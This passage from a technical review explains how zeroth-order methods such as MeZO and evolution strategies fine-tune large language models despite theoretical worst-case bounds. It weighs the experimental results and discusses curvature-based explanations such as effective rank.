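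| Duchi and colleagues | Convex, bounded slopes | One per sample | At least d²/ε² | 1/ε² |
| Duchi and colleagues | Convex, bounded slopes | Two per sample | d/ε² | 1/ε² |
| Zhang, Zhang and colleagues | Convex, bounded slopes | Exact | d·min(d, 1/ε²) | min(d, 1/ε²) |
| Wu and colleagues | Smooth convex | Exact | d/√ε | 1/√ε |
| Xia and Yuan | Smooth, any shape | Exact | d/ε² | 1/ε² |
| Xia and Yuan | Smooth, any shape | Reusable samples | d/ε⁴ | 1/ε⁴ |

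### How much one answer can reveal

A linear function shows where the factor of d comes from. Each exact evaluation gives one equation in the function's d unknown slopes. If those slopes can be any real numbers, infinitely many gradients fit the results of fewer than d evaluations.

Suppose the gradient is equally likely to point in any direction, and its slope is known along k perpendicular directions. The best estimate is the projection of the gradient onto the span of those directions, and its squared alignment with the true gradient averages k/d. Weight perturbation with N random directions achieves about N/(d + N), which is almost the same when N is small compared with d. Its estimates are then poor because the measurements contain little information about the gradient, so a better formula for combining them would hardly help.

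The limit is even clearer when each answer is only yes or no, such as whether one model beats another. If an algorithm fixes its random choices in advance, its final model depends only on the answers. Since k answers have 2^k possible sequences, the algorithm can end with at most 2^k different models. Choosing between two values for each of 7 billion parameters would therefore take 7 billion comparisons. Jamieson and colleagues proved that the number of comparisons needed to find the minimum of a strongly convex function grows at least in proportion to d, even if each comparison has a fixed probability of being right.

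This argument bounds how many models the answers can distinguish, but not how good those models are. If many settings of the weights would perform well, training doesn't have to find a particular one.

Labiad, Videau and colleagues (2025), in *Tuning without Peeking*, used the same limit as a guarantee against overfitting, which happens when a model does better on its training examples than on new ones. Their method, BBoxER, modifies a language model, compares the result with earlier versions on the training examples, and gives the optimizer only the outcome of the comparison. After b two-way comparisons, the data can have selected one of at most 2^b models. With so few to choose from, it is unlikely that the selected model owes much of its score to chance. For n training examples,

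P(|training accuracy − true accuracy| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·2^b·exp(−2nε²)

The number of parameters does not appear in this bound. GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, has 7,473 training examples. After 150 comparisons on them, the bound guarantees with 95% probability that training accuracy is within 8.5 percentage points of true accuracy. The guarantee weakens with every further comparison, so BBoxER can't be trained for long without losing it.

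Labiad and colleagues tested whether so few comparisons could improve a model. With a budget of 150 comparisons, they adjusted an instruction-tuned 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's normalization layers, which rescale activations. Its accuracy on GSM8K test problems rose from 80.0% to 82.9%, averaged over five runs. The same procedure made no clear difference to the 8-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1. In a single run with a budget of 300, adjusting 131,072 numbers in that model's attention layers raised its accuracy by 7.1 points.

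That last experiment adjusted far more values than it used evaluations. Labiad and colleagues accept that the evaluations needed to reach an optimum usually grow linearly with dimension, but suggest the problem's real dimension is probably much lower than the number of values they adjusted. The gains were also modest, and improving a model is easier than reaching an optimum.

### What the worst case assumes

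The lower bounds are theorems about worst-case functions, so no experiment can refute them. If a real model trains much faster than the bounds predict, its loss must lack the features that make those functions hard.

Those functions spread their slopes or curvature over all d directions. Jamieson and colleagues use bowl-shaped functions that curve equally in every direction, so an error in any parameter raises the function's value as much as the same error in any other. Zhang, Wu and colleagues give each coordinate a slope of the same size but unknown sign. A query can reveal a good deal about one of these signs, but not about all of them at once.

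Training would be easier if the loss had its slopes concentrated in a few parameters and the trainer could find them. If 100 known parameters had all the slope, the trainer could perturb only those, and d would be 100. Concentrated curvature would help even if the trainer did not know where it was. The descent lemma treats every direction as if it had the largest curvature, ℓ, but a large error in the update does no harm in a direction where the loss is flat. Malladi and colleagues argue that their method works because the loss of a pretrained model has a low effective rank, meaning that it curves appreciably in only a few directions.

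On a real loss, training can slow far less than in the worst case. "Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes" reports training a model with 13 billion parameters using 20,000 updates with one random direction each, 32 times as many updates as with backpropagation. If training had slowed in proportion to the number of parameters, it would have required about 8 trillion updates, 400 million times as many as were used. The comparison is rough, because the backpropagation runs used Adam rather than plain gradient descent and the two methods did not reach the same accuracy on every task, but neither difference is nearly large enough to explain the gap.

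## What has been trained by perturbing weights

How well random perturbation trains a real model depends heavily on the task and on the score the trainer measures. The computation required depends on more than the number of updates.

### MeZO

Malladi and colleagues called their method MeZO, for "memory-efficient zeroth-order optimizer". It is two-sided weight perturbation with one Gaussian direction per update. To avoid storing the noise, MeZO regenerates it from a random seed, which gives the same sequence every time:

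1. Pick a seed and a batch of examples.
2. Generate the noise from the seed, add σ times the noise to the weights, and measure the loss.
3. Restart the generator from the same seed, subtract 2σ times the noise, and measure the loss on the same batch.
4. Restart the generator and add σ times the noise, which restores the original weights.
5. Divide the difference between the losses by 2σ to get the slope. Restart the generator once more, and change each weight by its noise times the slope times the learning rate, in the direction that lowers the loss.

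The seed also reduces the storage a fine-tuned model needs. Anyone who has the original model can rebuild the fine-tuned one from the seed and the list of measured slopes. For 20,000 updates, the slopes take up 40 kilobytes, even if the model has 66 billion parameters.

The main experiments used OPT, a family of openly published language models. For each of 11 tasks, Malladi and colleagues took 1,000 training examples and ran MeZO for 20,000 updates with batches of 16. For comparison, they ran backpropagation with Adam for 625 updates with batches of 8. They also used MeZO to train two kinds of adapter, LoRA and prefix-tuning, which add a small set of trainable parameters and keep the original weights fixed. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices to some of the weight matrices. Prefix-tuning adds a few vectors that the model treats as extra context.

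The 13-billion-parameter model scored as follows, in per cent:

| Task | Before training | Backpropagation | MeZO, all weights | MeZO, best of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 58.8 | 92.0 | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| Does one text imply another? (RTE) | 59.6 | 70.8 | 66.1 | 70.8 |
| The same, with "maybe" (CB) | 46.4 | 83.9 | 67.9 | 69.6 |
| Yes/no questions (BoolQ) | 59.0 | 77.1 | 67.6 | 73.8 |
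| What a pronoun refers to (WSC) | 38.5 | 63.5 | 63.5 | 64.4 |
| Word meaning in context (WIC) | 55.0 | 70.1 | 61.1 | 61.1 |
| Checking answers about a paragraph (MultiRC) | 46.9 | 71.1 | 60.1 | 63.7 |
| Cause and effect (COPA) | 80.0 | 79.0 | 88.0 | 88.0 |
| Filling a gap in a text (ReCoRD) | 81.2 | 74.1 | 81.7 | 81.7 |
| Questions about a passage (SQuAD) | 46.2 | 84.9 | 84.7 | 84.7 |
| Questions about a passage (DROP) | 14.6 | 31.3 | 30.9 | 31.4 |

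Malladi and colleagues report that MeZO beat backpropagation or came within one percentage point of it on 7 of the 11 tasks, when the best of MeZO's three versions is counted for each task. The version that trains all the weights did so on 6.

Three of the seven are weak evidence. On COPA and ReCoRD, backpropagation left the model worse than before training, so matching it was easy. On WSC, backpropagation and MeZO both scored exactly 63.5%, and so did MeZO on the models with 30 and 66 billion parameters, which suggests that the models learned to give the more common answer. The clearest successes are SST-2, RTE, SQuAD and DROP. On the four tasks where MeZO fell short, its best version was 3 to 14 points behind. Longer training might narrow these gaps, since MeZO was often still improving after 20,000 updates.

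Malladi and colleagues compared MeZO at 30 and 66 billion parameters with the model before fine-tuning and with in-context learning, which puts solved examples in the model's input without changing its weights. They report no accuracy for backpropagation at these sizes. At 66 billion, MeZO beat both alternatives on five of six tasks, but on RTE it scored slightly below the model before fine-tuning. Its 85.0% on SQuAD came from prefix-tuning, because training all the weights did not work on that task with the settings they tried.

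### What MeZO's success depended on

Malladi and colleagues varied the conditions on RoBERTa-large, a model with 350 million parameters. Their most striking result concerns the prompt, the wording that turns a task into text prediction. To classify the sentiment of a review, for instance, the model reads the review followed by "It was" and a blank, and it predicts whether "great" or "terrible" fills the blank. With 16 training examples per class and 10,000 forward runs, removing the prompt had these effects on accuracy:

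| Task | With prompt | Without prompt | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 2 classes (SST-2) | 89.6% | 51.9% | 50% |
| Does one sentence imply another? 3 classes (SNLI) | 65.1% | 34.8% | 33% |
| Topic of a question, 6 classes (TREC) | 66.7% | 19.5% | 17% |

The model had essentially the same number of parameters with and without the prompt, so the variance of the gradient estimate, relative to the gradient, was also essentially the same. Parameter count therefore can't explain why one version learned and the other barely did.

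MeZO learned at about the same speed with all the weights, with LoRA and with prefix-tuning, over the first 5,000 updates on two tasks. LoRA usually trains less than 1% as many parameters as full fine-tuning, so if the number of updates needed grew in proportion to the number of parameters, training with LoRA should have been over a hundred times faster. Malladi and colleagues chose the learning rate separately for each version and used a larger σ for prefix-tuning.

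Averaging more directions per update did not help much either. With 10,000 forward passes in total, accuracy on SST-2 was 89.6% with one direction per update, 89.5% with four and 90.4% with sixteen. On TREC, one direction did best. These results agree with the descent lemma.

Measuring both losses on the same batch made a larger difference. Malladi and colleagues also tried a method that runs the model only once per update and subtracts the previous update's loss, which came from a different batch. With the same number of forward passes as 20,000 ordinary MeZO updates, it scored 73.0% on TREC, compared with MeZO's 92.7%, and 74.4% on SNLI, compared with 82.9%.

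Finally, they replaced the smooth loss with a non-differentiable score. For the classification tasks, they used accuracy. For SQuAD, on the 13-billion-parameter OPT model, they used F1, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the right one.

| Task | Before training | MeZO on the loss | MeZO on accuracy or F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 2 classes (SST-2) | 79.0 | 93.3 | 92.7 |
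| Sentiment, 5 classes (SST-5) | 35.5 | 53.2 | 48.9 |
| Implication (SNLI) | 50.2 | 83.0 | 82.7 |
| Question topic (TREC) | 32.0 | 94.3 | 68.6 |
| Questions about a passage (SQuAD) | 46.2 | 84.7 | 78.5 |

MeZO improved the model on every task, but on TREC it scored 26 points lower when it optimized accuracy instead of cross-entropy. This matters whenever the trainer sees only whether answers are right, and so can't compute cross-entropy.

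### What MeZO cost

MeZO took 32 times as many updates as backpropagation and did roughly 40 to 60 times as much computation. Each MeZO update ran 16 examples through the model twice, for a total of 640,000 single-example forward passes. Backpropagation ran 5,000 examples forward and then backward. The estimate assumes that the backward pass doubles or triples the computation per example.

Malladi and colleagues found that MeZO needed about half as many GPU-hours as backpropagation for a 30-billion-parameter model. MeZO fitted on one GPU, while backpropagation needed eight, which spent much of their time exchanging data. For smaller models, backpropagation needed fewer GPU-hours. At the speeds they measured, the full runs would take about 33 GPU-hours with MeZO and 63 with backpropagation at 30 billion parameters, 15 and 9.5 at 13 billion, and 4.5 and 0.14 at 1.3 billion. Malladi and colleagues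 warn that these times depend heavily on the implementation, and their backpropagation runs did not use common memory-saving techniques.

### Evolution strategies with thirty copies

In most of MeZO's tasks, the model gives a label or a short answer. Qiu and colleagues used evolution strategies (ES) on tasks in which the model writes out its reasoning and is rewarded for its final answer. They perturbed all the weights of models with up to 14 billion parameters, usually using only 30 perturbed copies per update.

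Their implementation deliberately omits mirrored pairs, reward ranking and Adam. Each copy always picks the most probable next token, so the same weights give the same answer every time, without the observation noise that comes from sampling.

On the Countdown number puzzles, they trained seven models for 500 updates, using 200 puzzles, and tested them on 2,000 others. They also ran three reinforcement-learning methods themselves, with the same total number of answers: GRPO; a variant of it called Dr.GRPO; and PPO, an older method that usually trains a second network to predict rewards. Accuracy on the test puzzles, in per cent, was:

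| Model | Before training | Best reinforcement learning | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.1 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 14.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 3.2 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

ES used the same settings throughout and scored highest on every model. Its advantage over reinforcement learning in general is less certain, because the choice of software library mattered almost as much as the choice of method. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO reached about 14% with one library and 28% with another. The better library produced the strongest reinforcement-learning result on six of the seven models, and Qiu and colleagues ran it with its default settings for mathematics. They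 tuned settings only for the other library, trying four combinations per model. More careful tuning might have narrowed the gap.

The comparison on mathematics is weaker. Qiu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems from the MATH dataset, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They found it competitive with models trained by PPO, GRPO and Dr.GRPO on five sets of test problems. But those models came from other groups, one of which had used different training problems. Qiu and colleagues also had no separate validation set, so they chose which versions of their own model to report partly by test scores. This tends to make ES look better than it would on new problems.

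ES produced its largest gains on puzzles the original models almost always failed. In ARC-AGI, a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and writes a program that applies it. With 50 copies per update and 1,500 updates, a 14-billion-parameter model improved from 0.2% to 29.5% on 200 unseen puzzles. A 3-billion-parameter model learned to solve four-by-four Sudoku. Qiu and colleagues give its improvement as 2.5% to 69.5% in one place and 2% to 66.5% in another. They did not run reinforcement learning on either task, but for ARC-AGI they cite another group's report that GRPO achieved minimal gains.

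They also trained a model to answer briefly, using two example questions and a reward based only on the length of the answer. With the best settings, ES and GRPO had similar average rewards, but the standard deviation of the reward across four runs was 0.004 to 0.008 with ES and 0.038 to 0.062 with GRPO. Very inaccurate gradient estimates can evidently give consistent results, at least on a task this simple. Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols, unless the reward included a large enough penalty for drifting from the original model. Models trained with ES never did this, even without such a penalty.

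An independent group found a smaller advantage. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) compared ES with GRPO on several mathematics and reasoning benchmarks and reported that the two were comparable. The published version, *Evolutionary Strategies at Scale lead to Catastrophic Forgetting* (Abdi and colleagues, 2026), states more cautiously that ES gets "closer to GRPO" and that models trained with ES lose some earlier abilities. Neither version supports the claim that ES is generally better, but both confirm that it can improve large models substantially.

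### How small the population can be

MeZO used one pair of perturbed copies of the model per update, whereas Qiu and colleagues used 30 copies. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cho and Han, 2026) argues that the difference comes mainly from how trainers measure and process the score.

If the reward is the fraction of correct answers in a batch, the two models in a mirrored pair may get exactly the same score. The pair then gives no information about which way to move. An ordinary loss almost never produces such ties, because any change in the weights changes it at least slightly. Cho and Han estimate the probability of a tie as

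q ≈ 1/√(4πB·p(1 − p)(1 − ρ))

where B is the number of questions in the batch, p is the model's accuracy, and ρ is the correlation between the two models' results on the same question. With N pairs, the probability that all of them tie is q^N.

For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the GSM8K mathematics problems, with batches of 16, p was 0.466 and ρ was 0.424. The formula gives a tie probability of 0.186, and Cho and Han measured 0.190 over 200 pairs. With two pairs per update, both tie in about 3.6% of updates. They repeated the measurement for three model sizes and four batch sizes, and the formula was off by 0.020 on average. In all 12 cases, five or fewer pairs gave at least a 95% chance that at least one did not tie.

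The formula does not include the number of parameters. A larger model can produce more ties, but only because its two perturbed versions tend to get the same questions right. With batches of four, the tie probability was 0.35 for the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 0.50 for the 7-billion-parameter model. With batches of 32, it was 0.14 and 0.13, respectively.

These numbers suggest that two pairs should usually be enough, but ES with two pairs failed when Cho and Han converted the differences in reward to z-scores. Suppose one pair differs by 0.25 and the other by 0.125. Their average is 0.1875 and their standard deviation is 0.0625, so the z-scores are +1 and −1. Differences of 0.0625 and 0 also become +1 and −1, so the update is the same length whether the perturbations changed the reward a lot or hardly at all. In the first case, the update also moves the model against the second perturbation,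 even though that perturbation improved the reward.

Cho and Han trained three Qwen models on GSM8K and TREC with two pairs per update. With z-scores, accuracy collapsed towards zero in all six cases. With the raw differences, accuracy never collapsed and improved in every case except the smallest model on GSM8K, where its accuracy was already low before training.

This shows that 30 copies are not always necessary, but it doesn't prove that z-scores always fail with two pairs. Both conditions used the same learning rate. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the typical raw difference would be about 0.13, so the updates with z-scores were probably five to eight times as long, and a lower learning rate might have prevented the collapse. The result also doesn't explain why Qiu and colleagues used 30 copies. They described 30 as surprisingly few, not as the minimum, and Cho and Han did not test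 the setup Qiu and colleagues used.

*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that ES needs a smaller population in a larger language model, so model size may have the opposite effect to the one the variance formula predicts.

### Starting from random weights

All these models had been pretrained on large amounts of text. *Approaching Backpropagation Accuracy with Weight Perturbation on MNIST*, which presents experiments from a 2023 master's thesis, shows how much harder it is to train from random weights. The task was to recognize handwritten digits, and the main network had one hidden layer of 100 units and 79,510 parameters in total. Each update used one random perturbation and two loss evaluations.

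After about 450,000 weight-perturbation updates with 10,000 images each, the network classified roughly 97.0% of test images correctly. Backpropagation reached 97.5–98% early in training. Weight perturbation reached 96.8% with 4,000 images per update, so increasing the batch size to 10,000 gained little.

A separate test allowed only ten passes through the 60,000 training images. Weight perturbation reached 90.2% and backpropagation 97.4%. The 90.2% is surprisingly high because ten passes with batches of 2,000 are 300 updates, and the same kind of network took about 50,000 updates to reach 92–93% in another experiment in the same study.

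Deeper networks were less stable. With five hidden layers, accuracy rose and then collapsed when each update used 4,000 images, but reached about 93% with 10,000. Averaging ten perturbations or lowering the learning rate made training more stable, but no deep network matched backpropagation.

MeZO fine-tuned a model with about 160,000 times as many parameters in less than a twentieth as many updates. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but parameter count alone would predict that MeZO needed more updates, not fewer. Larger attempts at training from scratch have also taken a lot of compute. For example, EGGROLL's best small language model used a population of about a million.

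### Total evaluations

Counting updates alone makes these experiments look more alike than they are. The table counts every time a perturbed model processed one example:

| Experiment | Parameters | Updates | Perturbed models per update | Examples per model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeZO on OPT | 13 billion | 20,000 | 2 | 16 | 640,000 |
| ES with two pairs | 0.5–7 billion | 200 | 4 | 16 | 12,800 |
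| ES on Countdown | 0.5–8 billion | 500 | 30 | 200 | 3 million |
| ES on ARC-AGI | 14 billion | 1,500 | 50 | 200 | 15 million |
| ES on Sudoku | 3 billion | 2,500 | 32 | 800 | 64 million |
| Handwritten digits, from scratch | 79,510 | 450,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 4.5 billion |

The totals for Countdown and ARC-AGI assume that every copy attempted the whole training set. The digit network also had to run each batch with unperturbed weights, which doubles its total to 9 billion.

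The amount of computation per evaluation also varies. MeZO runs the model once on each example because it only measures how probable the right answer is. In the ES experiments, each copy generates an answer, which takes one run per token. A 300-token answer takes 300 runs, although each run processes only one new token. In the mathematics experiments, answers could be up to 3,000 tokens long.

Even so, ES on Countdown used only 15,000 perturbations in total, about one for every 470,000 parameters of the 7-billion-parameter model. If training slowed in proportion to the number of parameters, so few perturbations should have barely improved the model.

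These experiments cover a fairly narrow set of tasks. The MeZO tasks call for a label, a choice or a short answer, and most of the ES tasks have answers that a program can check. None of the experiments taught a model a large body of new facts, trained it on people's preferences between answers, or had it carry out long tasks with external tools. Qiu and colleagues list combining ES with reinforcement learning among their next steps. MeZO's failure without a prompt suggests that perturbation would work worst on tasks least like the text prediction the model has already learned.

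## Why a few perturbations can be enough for a pretrained model

Pretraining does not make perturbation estimates of the gradient more accurate, so the question is why such poor estimates do so little harm. Most explanations rely on the curvature of the loss around pretrained weights, which researchers have mostly inferred rather than measured.

### Effective rank

The descent lemma treats every direction as if the loss had its largest curvature, ℓ, there. Malladi and colleagues proved a version for MeZO that uses the actual curvatures. These form a matrix called the Hessian, H, whose eigenvalues are the curvatures along d perpendicular directions. Their sum is the trace, tr(H), and the effective rank is the total curvature divided by the largest:

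r = tr(H)/ℓ

With Gaussian noise, the curvature term of the lemma becomes

(η²/2) · [(1 + 1/N) gᵀHg + tr(H)‖g‖²/N]

where gᵀHg is the curvature along the gradient multiplied by ‖g‖². The part with tr(H) comes from the random error. The squared length of that error is about d/N times that of the gradient, but the error points in all directions equally and so meets only the average curvature, tr(H)/d. The two d's cancel. The factor κ by which training slows is then at most

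κ = 1 + (r + 1)/N

instead of 1 + (d + 1)/N. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Zeroth-Order Optimization*, give a shorter derivation in which the largest safe learning rate is proportional to N/r rather than N/d.

If the loss has a curvature of 1 along 100 directions and 0 along the rest, r is 100. Training with a gradient estimated from one direction then takes about 102 times as many updates as training with the exact gradient, whether the model has a thousand parameters or 7 billion. The trainer doesn't need to know which 100 directions are curved.

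However, the other directions have to be extremely flat. Suppose a model with 7 billion parameters has a curvature of 1 in one direction and one millionth in each of the others. The small curvatures add up to 7,000, so r is about 7,000. If each were one thousandth, r would be about 7 million. The theorem also requires the bound on curvature to hold wherever an update might take the model, and these updates are long.

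Papers also differ in how they define effective rank. Dailey and colleagues use the square of the total curvature divided by the sum of the squared curvatures. Both definitions give 100 for 100 equally curved directions. But in the example with one curvature of 1 and 7 billion of one millionth, Dailey and colleagues' definition gives about 49 million rather than 7,000.

The evidence that r is small in language models is indirect. Studies of smaller trained networks have found a few large curvatures and many close to zero. Li and colleagues point out that computing the effective rank of a large language model takes too much computation to be practical, so it is hard to check whether r stays the same as models grow. MeZO used 32 times as many updates as backpropagation, with one direction per update, which taken literally gives an r of about 30. But Malladi and colleagues fixed both numbers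 of updates in advance and used Adam for backpropagation, so 30 is little more than a guess. It would also be circular to infer a low r from MeZO's success and then use it to explain that success.

### Signal, noise and the curvature penalty

Dailey and colleagues did the corresponding calculation for evolution strategies (ES) with z-scores. An update moves about α√((d − 1)/N) at right angles to the gradient and, on average, at most α along it. With 7 billion parameters (d) and 30 copies (N), the movement at right angles is at least about 15,000 times the average movement along the gradient.

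On a linear reward, moving sideways costs nothing. On a curved one, the expected gain per update is approximately

αρ‖g‖ − α²·tr(Q)/(2N)

where Q is the matrix of downward curvatures of the reward. The number ρ is the correlation between the copies' scores and how far each copy moved along the gradient. It is 1 when the reward is linear and the scores are exact, and lower when there is observation noise. The second term is the price of the sideways movement. Like MeZO's theorem, it contains the total curvature and not d.

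Suppose that the gradient has length 1, the largest curvature is 1 and lies along the gradient, N is 30 and ρ is 1. The formula gives the following gains at the best step size, which is N‖g‖/tr(Q) for ES:

| Method | Total curvature | Best step | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | Any | 1 | 0.5 |
| ES | 100 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| ES | 7 billion | 4.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ |

The 0.15 is slightly too high because the formula leaves out overshoot along the gradient, which limits the exact method to a gain of 0.5. Including overshoot lowers the ES gain to 0.11. This is 0.5 divided by 4.4, the κ that the effective-rank formula gives for r = 100. So with a total curvature of 100, ES achieves nearly a quarter as much per update as the exact gradient. If the curvature were 1 in every direction, ES would need more than 200 million updates to match one exact update.

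Dailey and colleagues did not measure tr(Q) in a language model, but their training runs put an upper bound on it. According to the formula, an update improves the model on average only if α is below 2Nρ‖g‖/tr(Q). They used α = 0.0005 and N = 30, so as long as the 7-billion-parameter model was improving, its tr(Q) must have been below 120,000 times ρ‖g‖. The evidence for flatness is again that training succeeded, and the bound assumes that the reward is approximately quadratic.

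The formula also predicts that adding copies helps only until the curvature penalty is small. To test this, Dailey and colleagues took checkpoints from a run on small Sudoku puzzles and applied 30 independent updates at each population size. The average gain per update rose with the population and levelled off at about 30 copies. Beyond that, the updates kept getting shorter, as the formula for sideways movement predicts, but this no longer improved the reward.

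The figure of 30 is specific to the test's fixed α, and a larger population allows a larger α. In the formula, the gain at the best step size is proportional to N as long as the penalty, rather than overshoot, is the limiting factor.

### Progress when every copy is worse than the parent

The same calculation explains what Dailey and colleagues call the ES paradox, in which the parent can keep improving even when every perturbed copy scores worse than it does. They studied this in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained for 500 updates on Countdown and on Sudoku, with each copy attempting all 800 training puzzles. Many copies beat the parent at first, but partway through training the share that beat it fell to zero and stayed near zero, while the parent's reward kept rising.

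The curvature formula gives an average loss of σ²·tr(Q)/2 for a copy with perturbation scale σ. The parent loses less because averaging over the N copies shrinks the noise, which makes its sideways movement equivalent to a perturbation of scale α/√N. With the paper's settings (σ = 0.001, α = 0.0005, N = 30), the parent loses 1/120 as much per update as each copy does.

Dailey and colleagues perturbed the model at several points in training, 300 times at each of several scales, to see how the reward changed around the parent. Around the original model, larger perturbations spread the scores out but barely changed their average. By update 100, they clearly lowered the average. By update 500, Sudoku scores at the σ used for training were several standard deviations below the parent's.

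The bad copies still carried information. When Dailey and colleagues tested the same 300 directions at different scales, the directions that did relatively well at a large scale usually did relatively well at a small one. In many dimensions, random perturbations all have nearly the same length, so curvature worsens their performance by similar amounts, and much of the difference between them comes from the slope.

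One might expect smaller perturbations to work better, since some of those copies do beat the parent. But training with σ = 0.0001 or 0.00025 made much less progress than with 0.001. Even though the model always chose its most probable token, its accuracy was jagged along any line through parameter space, because tiny changes in the weights flipped individual answers. This acts as observation noise, and small perturbations do not change the true reward enough to stand out from it. With noise of standard deviation s, the best scale in the quadratic model is

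σ = (2s²/tr(Q²))^(1/4)

At this scale, if noise and curvature account for most of the variation in scores, the average copy scores about √r/2 standard deviations below the parent, with r as Dailey and colleagues define it. The best of 30 copies typically scores about two standard deviations above their average, so when r is well above 16, usually none of them scores higher than the parent.

Dailey and colleagues also produced the paradox in an image classifier with 60,000 parameters that started from random weights, so it is not specific to pretrained models. Their account shows how ES can work despite its noise, but under that account pretraining matters only if it keeps the total curvature low.

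### A few curved directions

Liang, Song and colleagues (2026) hypothesize in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* that only a small set of directions has appreciable curvature when a language model is fine-tuned, and that this set does not grow in proportion to the number of parameters.

They tested this on Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using GSM8K mathematics problems, school science questions and puzzles about what a sentence refers to. For each combination of model, task and scale, they drew batches of 240 random perturbations, measured how each one changed accuracy on 320 fixed questions, and calculated the average improvement from the best of N perturbations. The improvement rose quickly with N and began to flatten at around 30 to 40. Larger models did not tend to need more perturbations.

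This flattening is weaker support than it looks, because the best of N random draws levels off on almost any landscape, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge. For normally distributed scores, the best of 10 is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 30 is 2.0, and the best of 50 is only 2.2. Improving directions are also easy to find on a smooth reward, however many parameters there are. The opposite of every uphill direction is downhill, so about half of all sufficiently small perturbations improve the model.

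More parameters could, however, increase the total curvature until even small perturbations did more harm than good. The share of perturbations that improved accuracy is therefore more informative. For GSM8K it was:

| Parameters | Accuracy before | σ = 0.0001 | σ = 0.0003 | σ = 0.001 | σ = 0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 61% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.5 billion | 80% | 86.7% | 63.3% | 44.2% | 0% |
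| 3 billion | 90% | 29.6% | 48.8% | 29.2% | 0% |
| 7 billion | 94% | 65.4% | 43.3% | 10.8% | 0% |

The smallest model did worst under perturbation. If every parameter contributed the same curvature, the largest should have done worst, because its total curvature would be 14 times that of the smallest. From 1.5 billion parameters upwards, though, the share at σ = 0.001 fell steadily, which would be unexpected if extra parameters were harmless. The larger models also had less room to improve. At 94% accuracy, one question out of 320 is about 5% of the possible gain. Liang and colleagues also chose the best perturbations using the same questions they scored them on.

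Liang and colleagues come closer to a measurement in an appendix, where they used perturbations instead of derivatives to estimate the curvature of the blurred GSM8K reward on 100 questions. They found that the curvature was concentrated in fewer directions in the larger models. They do not treat this as proof that larger models have fewer curved directions, and they did not measure the full set of curvatures.

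Their other evidence is that reward often rises and then falls if training continues with the same settings. They saw this when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100 GSM8K questions with ES, and less clearly with GRPO. On Countdown, reward fell on both the training puzzles and new ones. Larger ES populations delayed the decline and made it smaller.

Liang and colleagues reproduced this pattern with a quadratic reward in 128 dimensions, 16 with a curvature of 1 and 112 with a curvature of 0.05. The parameters settle quickly in the 16 sharply curved directions, which produces the early gain. Every update adds the same amount of random error in each direction, but errors take about 20 times longer to fade in the other 112, so they keep building up there long after the early gain is over. Error in each weakly curved direction eventually lowers the reward about as much as error in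 a sharply curved one, because each unit of error has less effect but more error accumulates. The 112 weakly curved directions therefore account for about seven eighths of the reward that is finally lost.

This qualifies the theorem about effective rank. A low effective rank allows fast early progress, but unless the trainer reduces the noise, where training ends up depends on how many directions have any curvature at all. Liang and colleagues recommend stopping early, enlarging the population over time or shrinking the steps. They note that a real model's performance may also decline for other reasons, such as drifting from one region of good solutions to another.

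### What the update does to the outputs

Li and colleagues start from the model's outputs instead of its curvature. A small update changes an output by the dot product of the update and that output's gradient. For an exact gradient step, the change in the outputs on any example therefore depends on the dot products between their gradients and those of the outputs on the training example.

Estimating the gradient from N random directions z replaces each of these dot products with an approximation. For two output gradients a and b, the approximation is the average of (a·z)(b·z) over the N directions. If a and b have length 1 and dot product c, the approximation has mean c and, for Gaussian z, standard deviation √((1 + c²)/N), which does not depend on the number of parameters. With 50 directions, the standard deviation is 0.2 if the gradients are identical and 0.14 if they are perpendicular.

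An update can be nearly perpendicular to the gradient and still change the outputs in roughly the right way, because most of its length is in directions that barely affect those outputs. To cover all pairs of outputs at once, Li and colleagues use the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem about how well random projections preserve distances. Their error bound is proportional to √(V ln V/N), where V is the number of outputs.

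In one experiment, gradients estimated by perturbation were used to train OPT models with 125 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters to classify the sentiment of reviews. The models' predictions over training became more similar to those from exact gradients as the number of perturbation directions increased from 1 to 100. With about 50 directions, they followed the exact-gradient predictions closely at all three sizes.

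The number of outputs matters more. In a small network with 50 directions per update, the error in the matrix of dot products, relative to the size of the matrix, was:

| Outputs | Relative error |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 1.47 |
| 1,000 | 3.69 |

With 100 outputs, the error bound is already larger than the quantity being estimated. The OPT models have a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, for which √(V ln V/N) is about 104 at N = 50, so the bound cannot explain why these models tracked the exact gradients so well. The likely reason is that only a few tokens matter in a sentiment task. Li and colleagues say that their analysis suits tasks with few effective outputs and does not cover long chains of reasoning. It therefore doesn't explain the ES results on Countdown or mathematics.

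Li and colleagues also assume that the learning rate is small enough to ignore curvature, but in the descent lemma, d matters only through the curvature term. Their result shows that the noise has little effect on the outputs being trained if the steps are small, but how small they must be still depends on curvature.

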